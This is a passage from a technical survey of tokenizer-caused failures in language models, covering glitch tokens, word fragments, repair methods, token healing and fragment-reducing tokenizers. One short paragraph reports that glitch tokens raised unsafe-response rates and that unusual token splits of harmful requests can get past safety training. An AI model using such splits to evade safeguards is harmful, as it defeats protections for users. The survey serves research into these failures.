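| Normal tokens that began to fail | 9.73% (about 10,300) | 6.48% (about 14,200) |
| Failing share of the vocabulary | 17.17% before, 18.91% after | 11.86% before, 12.74% after |

The deletions broke more tokens than they fixed. Many failing tokens are intermediate steps in building normal ones, so the deletions also split normal tokens such as "Infrastructure".

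In these new failures, the model could handle the strings as single tokens but not in pieces, so an unfamiliar split can cause a failure as well as fix one. The two parts of "rastructure" are also an unfamiliar sequence, because the tokenizer normally joins them when they are adjacent. A repair therefore succeeds even though the sequence is unfamiliar.

Deleting the rules for the parts as well did not consistently fix more tokens. The share of fixed tokens fell to 33.14% in Llama and rose to 44.23% in Qwen. Deleting the rules one level further down too brought the share to 37.84% in Llama and 38.61% in Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew with each level of deletion.

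### Replacing only the failing token

A more precise experiment leaves the merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer processes the text, a small program replaces the failing token's number with the numbers of its parts. The program makes this replacement only where the tokenizer has produced "rastructure" as a token, so "infrastructure" stays whole. Tang and colleagues compared several replacements in three models.

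| Replacement for each failing token | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its two parts | 38.4% fixed | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| The parts of those parts | 35.1% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| One level further | 39.2% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Single characters or bytes | 47.6% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| The best sequence found by testing | 85.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

The first row gives the cleanest estimate of how much harm the tokens cause, because its rule treats every failing token the same way, regardless of how the model responds. By this estimate, about two in five failures disappear when the model receives the same string as two tokens.

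The true share could be higher, because one of the two parts may also be a failing token. This method keeps that part, so the model may get one bad token in place of another.

It could also be lower, because some borderline tokens would pass if retested after almost any change to the input. The preprint does not control for this, for example by repeating the tests on the original tokens with slightly different wording and counting how many now pass all three.

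Smaller tokens can also make letters easier for a model to handle, even when nothing is wrong with the original token. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B how often the most common letter occurs in vocabulary entries of five to ten characters. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when the model received the text one character at a time. This general advantage may therefore explain some of the improvement in spelling and counting. Separate results for the repetition test would help check this, but the preprint doesn't give them for the two-part replacement.

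The row for single characters shows the limits of the explanation from poor vectors. About half of the failing strings still failed when the model received them in the smallest possible pieces. For an English string these are ordinary letters, whose vectors are certainly well trained. The original token's vector can't be the only obstacle in those cases, although a long run of single letters is itself an unusual input. (The figures in this row allow any length. With the limit of eight extra tokens that applies to the other rows, only 32% to 36% were fixed.)

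### Choosing a replacement by testing it

GlitchPatch itself searches for a replacement that works. It considers every sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes, including sequences that BPE would never produce, and ranks them with a quick estimate of reliability. It then tests up to eight candidates on twelve questions, four for each of the three tasks, and scores each candidate $p$ for the failing token $g$ as

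$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of questions the model failed with the original token but now gets right, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number it passed with the original token but now gets wrong. The number it passed originally is $m_+$, and $\Delta$ is the number of added tokens. A candidate must also pass three check questions. The highest-scoring candidate must then pass four more before GlitchPatch stores it.

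This procedure fixed 85.10% of failing tokens on average across ten models, from 80.50% in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.04% in Llama 3.1 70B. That is a good result for a repair tool, but it does not show that bad tokens cause 85% of the failures. GlitchPatch chooses a sequence because the model can repeat, spell and count it, and the final tests reword the same three tasks. The result therefore measures how often at least one split works, which is more likely when a token has many possible splits.

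In Qwen3.8-27B, the share of fixed tokens does rise with the number of possible splits, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three splits to 98.7% for tokens with more than fifty. But 85.4% is already about twice the rate for the two-part replacement, and chance can explain little of that difference when there are at most three splits to try. Most of the gap more likely arises because GlitchPatch builds replacements only from tokens that passed the tests themselves. If so, many failing tokens have parts that also fail, as in the nested families around " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the two-part replacement would understate the effect of the tokens. Reporting the success of the two-part replacement separately for tokens with two normal parts would show whether this explanation is right.

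Tang and colleagues also report that GlitchPatch damaged no normal tokens in any model. This follows from the design, because the program replaces only tokens on its list of failures and the model's input is otherwise unchanged. They also ran a more informative check, testing whether a replacement disturbs the text around it. They asked three models 1,500 questions about the words near a repaired token, and the repair changed six answers from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

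### Effects on prediction and on other tasks

The tests so far use isolated strings. To measure the effect in running text, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 failing tokens from each of the ten models and had another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, write a passage of about 200 tokens around each one. They compared how well the original model predicted the passage with and without the GlitchPatch replacement. With the replacement, the loss per byte fell by 8.4% on average over the whole passage, and by 3.8% over the 32 tokens that followed the string.

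The second figure is the better evidence that a failing token disturbs what comes after it, because it covers the same 32 tokens in both conditions. The whole-passage figure also includes how well the model predicts the failing token itself. Predictions before that token can't change. If all the later text improves by 3.8%, as the first 32 tokens do, it contributes less than 3.8 points of the 8.4% reduction, so more than half of the reduction must come from the string itself.

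This fits the earlier account of output vectors, since training keeps the scores of rare tokens low. Spelling the same letters with two common tokens may do much less harm.

The replacements also helped with the three other tasks described earlier, which were not used to choose the replacements. The figures are averages over five models.

| Task | Original token | With GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
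| Question about something with that name | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Using the string as a name in program code | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 67.8% |

These gains are strong evidence that the tokens matter when an answer depends on the exact string. Copying a sentence resembles the repetition test, but completing code is a fairly different skill. Even after the repair, the models got about a third of the answers wrong, so a good part of the original difficulty came from the tasks or the strings.

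The same replacement made almost no difference to ordinary benchmark questions. In 489 cases, a question put to one of the ten models contained a failing token that GlitchPatch could replace. The replacement corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. Before the replacement, the models did about as well on these questions as on the rest. They answered 66.1% correctly, compared with the 66.4% expected from their overall scores on the four benchmarks, weighted by the number of cases from each.

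This comparison suggests that a single bad token does not generally disrupt a model. In most questions, the surrounding words seem to provide enough context. A bad token may still cause trouble in particular cases, and 489 is not a large number.

Tang and colleagues found a larger effect on safety. They put failing tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and another model judged 23.4% of the responses unsafe. With the replacements, it judged 6.1% unsafe. Retokenization can also make responses less safe. Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that a carefully chosen unusual split of a harmful English request can get past a model's safety training, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026). An unsafe answer therefore does not necessarily indicate an under-trained token.

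### Changing the vector instead of the tokens

If a poorly trained vector causes the failure, replacing it with a better one should fix the failure without changing the text or the token. GlitchEdit, an earlier method from the same group, tests this almost directly. It mixes the failing token's vector with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens, tries different proportions in steps of a tenth, and keeps a mixture only if the model's behaviour improves. It leaves the network's layers unchanged.

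In the preprint's comparison, GlitchEdit fixed an average of 58.39% of the failing tokens, ranging from 50.77% to 66.37% across models. Many failures can therefore disappear when one row of numbers is changed. This is the best direct support for the vector explanation, and it shows that the later layers can produce the right answer in these cases.

However, GlitchEdit also selects its repairs by testing them, trying up to a hundred mixtures for each token. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit changes the output vector as well, so a successful repair doesn't show whether the input or the output vector caused the problem. The 42% of tokens that it didn't fix are just as hard to interpret, because their vectors may already have been adequate, or a suitable vector may exist that no mixture of neighbours can produce.

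GlitchCleaner instead changes the model's processing by adding small trainable matrices to the network, with a gate that switches them on only for the failing tokens. Its developers report that it repairs 86.88% of glitch tokens, while Tang and colleagues measured 70.73%. The added matrices are trained on examples of correct behaviour, so they can compensate for a fault wherever it arises. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether the vector was the cause.

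The third method corrects the activations, the numbers that the layers compute as they process text. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports an average repair rate of 50.06%, against 36.79% for a simpler rule that adjusts the same positions by a fixed amount. In the preprint's comparison, GlitchProber's method fixed only 24.63%. The low figure could mean that corrections in the later layers come after the misread token has already affected the rest of the text, or equally that the method is crude.

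Different models and stricter tests probably explain part of the gap between the original figures and the reruns. The group that ran the comparison also developed GlitchPatch and may not have tuned the other methods equally well. The reruns are still the only figures for these methods on the same tokens and models.

### Pairs of well-trained partial characters

The experiments above all start from tokens that fail by themselves. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead looked for failing combinations of tokens that appeared well trained, in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. They used partial UTF-8 tokens, which Land and Bartolo trace to the same step-by-step merging that leaves word fragments.

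One example is the string "ट能", a Devanagari letter followed by a Chinese character. Qwen2.5 encodes it as two tokens. The first holds the first two of the Devanagari letter's three bytes, E0 A4. The second holds the remaining byte, 9F, and the whole Chinese character. Each token is common enough in its own language, but the two almost never occur together. When asked what the string meant, the model couldn't identify the Devanagari letter.

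To find such pairs, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the less-trained half. They joined pairs of the remaining partial tokens into strings that mix two scripts, and kept only the strings that the tokenizer encodes as those two tokens. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with nearly the same ranks. They also gave the models the original strings retokenized so that token boundaries fell between characters. They counted a string as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it with any of four prompts.

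| Model | Partial-character pairs | Complete-token pairs | Same strings, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% failed | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column also shows results for the same models and text, but with the text split into different tokens. Failures became less common in four of the five models and nearly disappeared in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, even though the new token sequences were longer and the tokenizer would never produce them. Command R did slightly worse. Jang and colleagues could not explain why, but they suggest that its vocabulary, about twice as large as the others, may have affected how well it learned its tokens.

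These results show that a token can cause trouble without being rare. They fit the second route to failure described earlier, in which training gives a token a vector that works well in only one setting. The indicators don't prove that every token in the upper half had ample training, but the complete-token pairs had similar ranks and mostly passed.

The inference from partial characters to word fragments is less secure. A partial character is ambiguous. The bytes E0 A4, for example, can begin any of 64 characters, so the model needs the next token to identify which one. The token " practition" represents the same letters whatever follows. Jang and colleagues didn't test word fragments, but their method would suit them well. An experiment could pair common fragments with endings that never follow them in ordinary text, and compare the results with those for pairs of equally common whole words.

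### How well models tolerate unusual tokenizations

If unfamiliar token sequences always caused failures, a model should collapse when every word is split in an unusual way. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 English benchmarks, comparing the canonical tokenization with a random one, drawn from all the finer ways of splitting the text, and with a split into single characters.

| Model | Performance kept, random split | Performance kept, single characters |
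|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The first two models perform well on input unlike anything in their training. The percentages overstate how well the third, OLMo 2, performs, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. On one science test with four options per question, its score fell from 77.0% to 39.6%. It kept about half of its score, but only 28% of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

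This tolerance depends on training to follow instructions. When their prompt was split into single characters, models without that training wrote repetitive text with misspellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues reproduced this effect of training by fine-tuning a small Llama model on instructions and answers, after which 79% of the words it wrote were common English words. When they left out the markers that separate the instruction from the answer, the figure was 7%.

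Their explanation is that both kinds of model recognise the words but treat them as misspellings. When prompted to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typing errors, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 90.8% of cases and the instructed version in 92.0%. Neither could reliably distinguish an odd split from a real misspelling. The base model then continues in the apparent style of the text, while the instructed model writes a normal answer.

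The same thing could happen with a fragment such as " practition", which appears in training mostly inside real misspellings. The fragment might signal careless writing to a base model, which might then add errors of its own. It would then cause odd behaviour even though training had fitted its vector correctly to its few examples. Zheng and colleagues changed the whole prompt, so their results don't show whether one fragment is enough to cause this.

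Random splits are also an imperfect test of how a model handles long fragments. A word has many more splits into short pieces than into long ones, so a random split usually produces short, common tokens such as "pr" and "act". A model could handle these well and still have trouble with a long fragment such as "rastructure".

English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the comparison in 27 languages and on six tasks. Compared with the canonical tokenization, random splits lowered scores by an average of 23.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting the text into single characters lowered them by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

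Longer input could explain part of these losses, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tried unusual splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. These splits are closer to a text with a few fragments, because most tokens are probably still long and only some boundaries have moved. The scores below are for a multilingual science test, using splits with up to 5% more tokens than the canonical one.

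| Language | Canonical | Unusual split of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Across the 24 languages with results, the average loss is 2.8 percentage points. The test has about 1,000 questions per language, so a one-point difference means little, but the losses in Arabic and Hungarian are too large to dismiss. Moving the token boundaries can therefore lower scores without adding many tokens, although scores in English hardly drop.

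Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences between languages to the number of tokens per word, with larger losses in languages that have more. They add that this number correlates with how much text in the language the model saw in training, and their study can't separate the two. Nearly all the published cases of fragments are English, so the effect in languages such as Hungarian could be considerably worse than those cases suggest.

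Extra training on unusual splits raised accuracy but did not reduce the relative loss in accuracy that such splits cause. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on an English science test, with each question in up to thirty different tokenizations. Average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text. The relative loss from an unusual split was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it.

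## Prompts that end in the middle of a word

A fragment can lead to odd text when a prompt stops partway through a word, even if training has fitted the fragment's vector well. The tokenizer encodes only the letters typed so far, so the prompt ends in a fragment and the model has to complete the word. In the training text, however, the whole word was a single token, so the fragment was never followed by the word's usual ending.

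Suppose GPT-2 has to continue "She is a nurse practition". In the OpenWebText counts given earlier, the text " practition" occurs 24,601 times: 9,942 times in the token " practitioner", 14,646 times in " practitioners" and 13 times as the separate fragment. (These are probably counts of files, but that doesn't affect the argument.) One of the two normal words follows in 24,588 cases, or 99.95%, so anyone who read the text as letters would expect "er" next.

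GPT-2 could learn what follows the fragment token only from the other 13 cases, in which the word did not end normally. The merge rules always join " practition" to a following "er" or "ers" token, so neither pair can occur in the training text. The letters "er" can follow the fragment only inside some other token, as in the misspelling "practitionerr", which becomes " practition" and "err".

A model that learned these statistics perfectly would give the token "er" a probability of zero. More examples of the fragment wouldn't fix this, as they would for an under-trained token. If the fragment had occurred alone 13 million times, training would only have pushed the probability of "er" coming next closer to zero.

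### The probability the model should give

A prompt fixes the letters but not the tokens. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, therefore add up all the token sequences that could have produced the typed letters. For a typed text $s$, let $\text{cover}(s)$ be the set of sequences that the tokenizer can produce, whose text begins with $s$, and whose last token reaches or passes the end of $s$. The probability that the letters $c$ come next is then

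$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in \text{cover}(sc)} P(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \in \text{cover}(s)} P(\tau)}$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the model's probability for the sequence $\tau$, and $sc$ is the typed text followed by $c$. The ordinary procedure computes $P(c \mid \text{encode}(s))$ instead, where $\text{encode}(s)$ is the canonical tokenization of the prompt. It keeps one member of the set and drops the rest. Phan and colleagues call the difference between the two results tokenization bias.

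With the earlier words of the example fixed, nearly all the probability belongs to three tokens:

| Token that covers the typed letters | Share, from the counts | What follows " practition" |
|---|---|---|
| " practitioners" | 59.53% | "ers" |
| " practitioner" | 40.41% | "er" |
| " practition" | 0.05% | almost anything else |

The correct calculation adds the first two rows and gives "er" a probability of at least 99.95%. The ordinary procedure uses only the last row. (In a real prompt the context changes the shares, so "She is a nurse" would favour the singular.)

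The share in the last row is close to the ratio that Sun and colleagues use to identify fragments. When this ratio is lower, the ordinary procedure can discard more of the correct probability. A fragment at the start of a word is therefore one of the worst places for a prompt to stop. A fragment at the end of a word, such as "ortunately", doesn't cause this problem because the word is already complete.

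This makes the mechanism a poor explanation for the GPT-2 cases described earlier. A prompt that ends at " volunte" discards over 99.9% of the correct probability, yet " volunte" behaved normally. "ortunately" should have behaved normally under this mechanism, but it behaved like a glitch token. However, the prompts are unknown, so the fragments may not have been at the end of them.

### The effect in trained models

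Real models can give the right ending a probability close to zero, but not exactly zero, because the softmax gives every token some probability. The table compares prompts that stop inside a token with the same prompts shortened to the previous token boundary.

| Model | Prompt ends with | Right continuation | Same text, from the token boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | "of the blind, the " (with a final space) | 0.0000005 | 0.98 |
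| OLMo 2 1B | "Hello wor" | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | "natural language processin" | 0.002 | 0.79 |

The GPT-2 example comes from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024). The model completed the proverb about the one-eyed man when the prompt had no final space, but wrote about "the ills of the world" when it did. The token " one" begins with a space, so the prompt with the final space stops inside that token.

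*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo's two most probable next tokens after "Hello wor" were "l" and a comma, in that order. The model was about 60 times less likely to complete "Hello world" from this prompt than from "Hello" alone, even though the prompt contained more of the phrase.

The Llama prompt ends in the token "in", which is too common to be under-trained. Phan and colleagues also saw the bias in a six-layer model they trained on random strings made from two letters. The vocabulary had only seven tokens, so rare tokens were unlikely. The model's predictions were severely biased after some prompts, and their method recovered the true probabilities from the same model.

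The bias can arise whenever one token's text is the beginning of another's, even without byte-pair encoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes it in a tokenizer that always takes the longest matching entry.

### Chinese, German and program code

English speakers can usually avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space after it. But Chinese has no spaces between words, German joins words into compounds, and program code runs punctuation marks together, so in all three a complete word or symbol may be only part of a token. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the partial token problem and measure how often it happens and how it affects the output.

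In Chinese Wikipedia, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, 50% to 68% of the boundaries after punctuation marks did so with six of the seven tokenizers, and 16% to 33% with Gemma's. In German, the rate was 3% to 8% for most tokenizers and about 37% for two. The high figure looks doubtful, because one of those two, Llama 3's, yielded about as many German test prompts as the others.

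To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the beginning of the answer. The supplied text ended with a complete word or punctuation mark that was only part of a token. For comparison, they removed the partial token and let the model continue from the previous token boundary. The prompt contained the full text in both cases, so the correct continuation was unambiguous.

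| Model | Text | Correct when the prompt ends inside a token | Correct from the token boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | German | 16.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Code | 5.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 27.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 5.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | German | 17.8% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Code | 4.0% | 99.6% |

Across all six models, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points. The average log-probability of the right next token fell by 2.3 to 7.5. If these are natural logarithms, the right token became roughly 10 to 1,900 times less likely. In a second set of tests, on translation and code completion, accuracy fell by 31 to 71 points.

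Some of the errors are small, such as an extra space or a missing underscore, but others change the meaning. One German sentence said that a path had "Steinstufen" (stone steps). When the prompt ended in "Stein", Qwen3-32B continued with "platten", which turned the steps into stone slabs. The result is correct German, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect an error. When the prompt ended at the token boundary, in "Ste", the model completed the word correctly.

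The tokens at the end of these prompts include the Chinese word 是 ("is") and the closing bracket, two of the most common symbols in their kinds of text. This is strong evidence that well-trained tokens can cause serious errors. It is also evidence that the problem is not limited to fragments, since both have many uses of their own.

Xu and colleagues compared different sizes within several model families and found that the larger models lost at least as much accuracy as the smaller ones. They suggest that a larger model has learned more exactly which token pairs the tokenizer produces, so it gives a forbidden pair a lower probability. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the mechanism. Tang and colleagues, however, found that larger models fail on fewer isolated tokens, so the two kinds of failure probably have different causes.

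These results are consistent with the finding that models can often interpret text split into unusual tokens. A model may interpret "process", "in" and "g" as "processing" when all three are in the prompt, but still give "g" a tiny probability when it has to generate that token.

### Token healing

The best-known remedy is token healing. It removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model generate that piece of text again, with freedom to choose a longer token. For "She is a nurse practition", it works like this:

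1. Encode the prompt. Its last token is " practition".
2. Remove that token, but keep a record of its text. The prompt now ends in " nurse".
3. Compute the model's probabilities for the next token. Set them to zero for every token that doesn't begin with " practition", and rescale the rest.
4. Choose a token from those that remain, then continue as usual.

Three tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary pass the filter in step 3. If the model's probabilities matched the counts, it would produce " practitioner" or " practitioners" 99.95% of the time. The typed letters stay in the output, and the model can again use a token it was trained on.

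The method adds little computation. Hayase and colleagues measured an average of 0.43 extra tokens of computation on English prompts that they cut at random points. But the program must be able to restrict the model's choice of tokens, so the method is unavailable to users who can only send text. They can still delete the unfinished word before sending the prompt.

Removing one token is not always enough. Vieira and colleagues give the example "Hello, worl", which GPT-2 encodes as "Hello", a comma, " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and then requires the next token after " wor" to begin with "l". The most likely one is "l" again, and the model goes on to write "worlwide". The method would have to remove " wor" as well to reach " world". The sequence with " world" has 98% of the probability among all token sequences that cover the typed text.

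Token healing can also lead to the wrong word. In a programming test that Phan and colleagues used, the code misspelled a variable name as "delimeter", and the prompt stopped after "delim". CodeLlama 7B, a model for program code, continued with "ter". With token healing it wrote "iter", which gives the correctly spelled "delimiter", a single token. Both answers broke the program. In another case, healing turned the start of "collatz", the name of a mathematical sequence, into "collapse". Phan and colleagues' byte-level method completed both names correctly.

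*Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) extends the idea by removing several tokens and forcing the model to match the removed text character by character. Hayase and colleagues compared how well these methods predict the next character after a random cut. ByteSampler, in the last row, is their own method.

| Method | OLMo 2 1B, English | Qwen3 1.7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
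| No correction | 29.5% correct | 32.8% correct |
| Remove one token (token healing) | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Remove two tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Remove four tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Removing four tokens works slightly worse than removing two. Hayase and colleagues think this is because the model then often rebuilds the typed text from unusual tokens. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that contains "_", "a" and "_a". If the method removes "_a" and the model chooses "_" first, only "a" can match the rest of the text. But the tokenizer always joins these two, so the method recreates the original problem.

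### Summing over all the possible tokens

A method that uses the full sum avoids these errors, but the number of sequences is a problem. Even "Hello, worl" has 36,608 in its covering for GPT-2. Vieira and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable sequences as they read through the text. In their tests on four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, keeping more than about eight groups of sequences improved the results little, probably because a few sequences hold nearly all the probability.

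ByteSampler instead discards every sequence that the tokenizer could never produce. A BPE sequence is valid exactly when each neighbouring pair in it is valid, so the program can check pairs rather than re-encode whole texts. The remaining sequences are identical until near the end of the prompt, where they branch into a small tree.

The program samples one path through this tree according to its probability, and the model then continues with ordinary tokens. For random strings of 100 characters, the average computation rose from 23.5 tokens to 24.2. Phan and colleagues' method needed 25.6 when it reused earlier computations.

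In Xu and colleagues' repetition tests, ByteSampler brought accuracy to 100% for every model and kind of text they tried it on. Token healing brought Qwen3-32B to 99.1% in Chinese, 94.1% in code and 83.2% in German, where shortening the prompt to the token boundary did better, at 89.5%. Hayase, Liu and Smith co-wrote both the ByteSampler paper and this evaluation, so an independent test would be useful.

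In practice, the simpler method of removing tokens may work nearly as well as the exact method. Phan and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7B on programs with a random piece missing, in a format where the model continues directly from the cut. The model solved 45.0% of the problems with ordinary tokens, about 63% with each of the two methods that remove tokens, and 63.9% with their exact method.

The same sums can produce a whole text one byte at a time, which lets models with different vocabularies combine their predictions. This is slower than generating tokens, because one token stands for several bytes and each byte needs its own step. Correcting the end of a prompt requires the calculation only once.

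A more drastic remedy is to retrain the model to work with bytes, so that a prompt can't stop inside a longer token, but this has its own problems. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes such a conversion of a model with 27 billion parameters. When an early version always chose the most probable byte, it filled the 16,384-byte limit without giving an answer on 34 of 198 hard science questions. The original model did this on none. The paper attributes these failures mainly to training examples that never showed the model where a long answer should stop.

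Developers can also split some tokens at random during training so that the model sees the forbidden pairs. According to Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek did this with some punctuation tokens in DeepSeek-V3, but the company published no comparison that isolates the effect. Phan and colleagues tried random splitting in a two-letter toy language where an "A" should follow another "A" 60% of the time. With ordinary tokenization, the model would predict a probability of zero. When half of the training texts had no "AA" token, the model predicted 43%, so the bias was smaller but still there.

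### Where the problem arises in use

Code completion is the clearest case, because an editor may request a suggestion whenever the programmer pauses, even halfway through a name. Xu and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a code editor, described the problem in January 2025 and called for solutions.

A program that cuts a document into chunks of a fixed number of characters and asks a model to continue one will also usually produce such a prompt. Hayase and colleagues estimate that a random 100-character piece of OLMo 2's training text has about an 80% chance of ending inside a word.

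Pre-filled answers carry the same risk. A developer may write the first few characters of the reply, for example to make the model produce a data file in a fixed format. If those characters end in a quotation mark, and the vocabulary has a token for a quotation mark followed by a colon, the prompt stops inside a token even though the mark looks complete to the developer.

Future tokenizers could cause this problem in ordinary English. *SuperBPE* (2025) proposes tokens that span several words. With such a vocabulary, a prompt that ends with a complete word could still end inside a token.

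Chat systems mostly avoid this problem because the chat template puts special tokens between the user's message and the reply. No ordinary token can cross these markers, in training or in use, so the reply always begins at a genuine token boundary. If a user's message ends in " practition", a marker ends the turn after the fragment, and the model doesn't have to finish the word with "er". If the reply uses the word, the model can write " practitioner" as one token.

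CodeLlama's usual fill-in-the-middle format works in a similar way, placing a marker between the unfinished code and the model's answer. With ten attempts per problem, the model solved 84.0% of problems with ordinary tokens and 84.1% with the exact method. Without a marker at the cut, it solved 66.5% with ordinary tokens.

The mechanism therefore can't explain most of the failures reported from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in which users put the strange string inside a message and the model began a new reply instead of continuing the user's text.

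## Models trained with fewer fragments

The most direct test of whether fragments harm a model is to train one model with them and another without them. Several groups have run experiments close to this, but none changes only the fragments. When the vocabulary has a fixed size, other tokens replace the fragments, and those tokens can improve the model by themselves.

### Dropping a fragment once a merge has used it up

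Picky BPE, the method of Chizhov and colleagues, builds a vocabulary in the usual way but checks after every merge whether the two joined tokens are still needed. For a merge of $a$ and $b$, it calculates what share of the first token's occurrences the merge has just absorbed:

$$\text{IoS}(a) = \frac{f(a,b)}{f(a)}$$

Here $f(a,b)$ is the number of times the pair occurs and $f(a)$ is the number of times $a$ occurs just before the merge. IoS stands for "intersection over self". If the share reaches a chosen threshold, the program deletes $a$ from the vocabulary and splits its remaining occurrences back into smaller tokens. It treats $b$ the same way.

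In the counts given earlier for " practition", the merge that makes " practitioners" uses 14,646 of the fragment's 24,601 occurrences. This share, 0.595, is below a threshold of 0.9, so the program keeps the fragment. The later merge that makes " practitioner" uses 9,942 of the remaining 9,955 occurrences, a share of 0.999, so the program deletes it.

Because the program checks one merge at a time, it can miss a fragment with many endings. If a token starts with 1,000 occurrences and each of four merges takes half of what is left, only about 60 remain, but the share taken by any one merge never rises above 0.5.

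A deleted token can return to the vocabulary. The tokenizer may delete "he" after an early merge absorbs most of its occurrences into "the", but "he" is common enough by itself for BPE to make it again. The tokenizer therefore stores merges and deletions in one ordered list and replays both when it encodes new text.

In an English and German vocabulary of 8,192 entries, a threshold of 0.9 replaced 160 tokens and a threshold of 0.6 replaced 805. The deleted tokens include " Chicag", " algorith" and "roprietary", and the new ones include " renovated" and " overcoat". Encoded text became 0.3% to 0.4% shorter at 0.9 and about 1% shorter at 0.6.

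Chizhov and colleagues then trained small translation models. In the model with ordinary BPE, most of the tokens that Picky BPE would delete were rare and had short input vectors. In the Picky BPE model, the tokens that replaced them had vectors of normal length. The researchers argue from this that their method reduces the risk of hallucination, but they didn't give the models a repetition test or look for hallucinations.

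They measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares the wording with that of a human translation, and COMET, which uses a trained model to score the translation. The ranges below cover four thresholds.

| Translation | BLEU, ordinary BPE | BLEU, Picky BPE | COMET, ordinary BPE | COMET, Picky BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 30.1 | 30.0–30.6 | 0.431 | 0.431–0.434 |
| German to Estonian | 19.4 | 19.8–19.9 | 0.516 | 0.520 |
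| Ukrainian to Estonian | 16.9 | 15.8–17.2 | 0.506 | 0.508–0.511 |

The BLEU differences are mostly within the margins of error, which range from 0.7 to 1.5. At least one threshold gave a significantly better COMET score for each language pair. But the significance test resamples the test sentences, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result. With separate vocabularies of 32,768 entries for English and German, COMET rose from 0.418 to between 0.428 and 0.430 at the three milder thresholds and fell to 0.416 at the strictest.

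### Keeping fragments inside the tokenizer

Lian and colleagues' Scaffold-BPE keeps fragments out of the model's input the same way Shao's tokenizer does. It applies all the merges and then splits any fragment that remains. For example, it splits "zona" into "zon" and "a", and a more frequent token takes the place of "zona" in the vocabulary.

Chizhov and colleagues object that splitting fragments at the end doesn't match how the vocabulary was built. Suppose BPE makes "he", drops it as useless, and later makes "er". In the word "there", an encoder that splits only at the end first joins "h" and "e", which leaves no "e" before the "r" to form "er". When it then splits "he", the word is left as five single letters. With their strictest threshold, splitting only at the end made encoded English text 0.5% longer than ordinary BPE did, while replaying the deletions in order made it 0.8% shorter.

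Lian and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind. They trained pairs of language models with 32,000-entry vocabularies on the Pile, a large collection of English text. The table gives the models' average accuracy on seven tests of common-sense reasoning.

| Model size | Training tokens | Ordinary BPE | Scaffold-BPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million parameters | 100 billion | 50.8% | 52.1% |
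| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 100 billion | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| 468 million | 300 billion | 52.3% | 54.1% |

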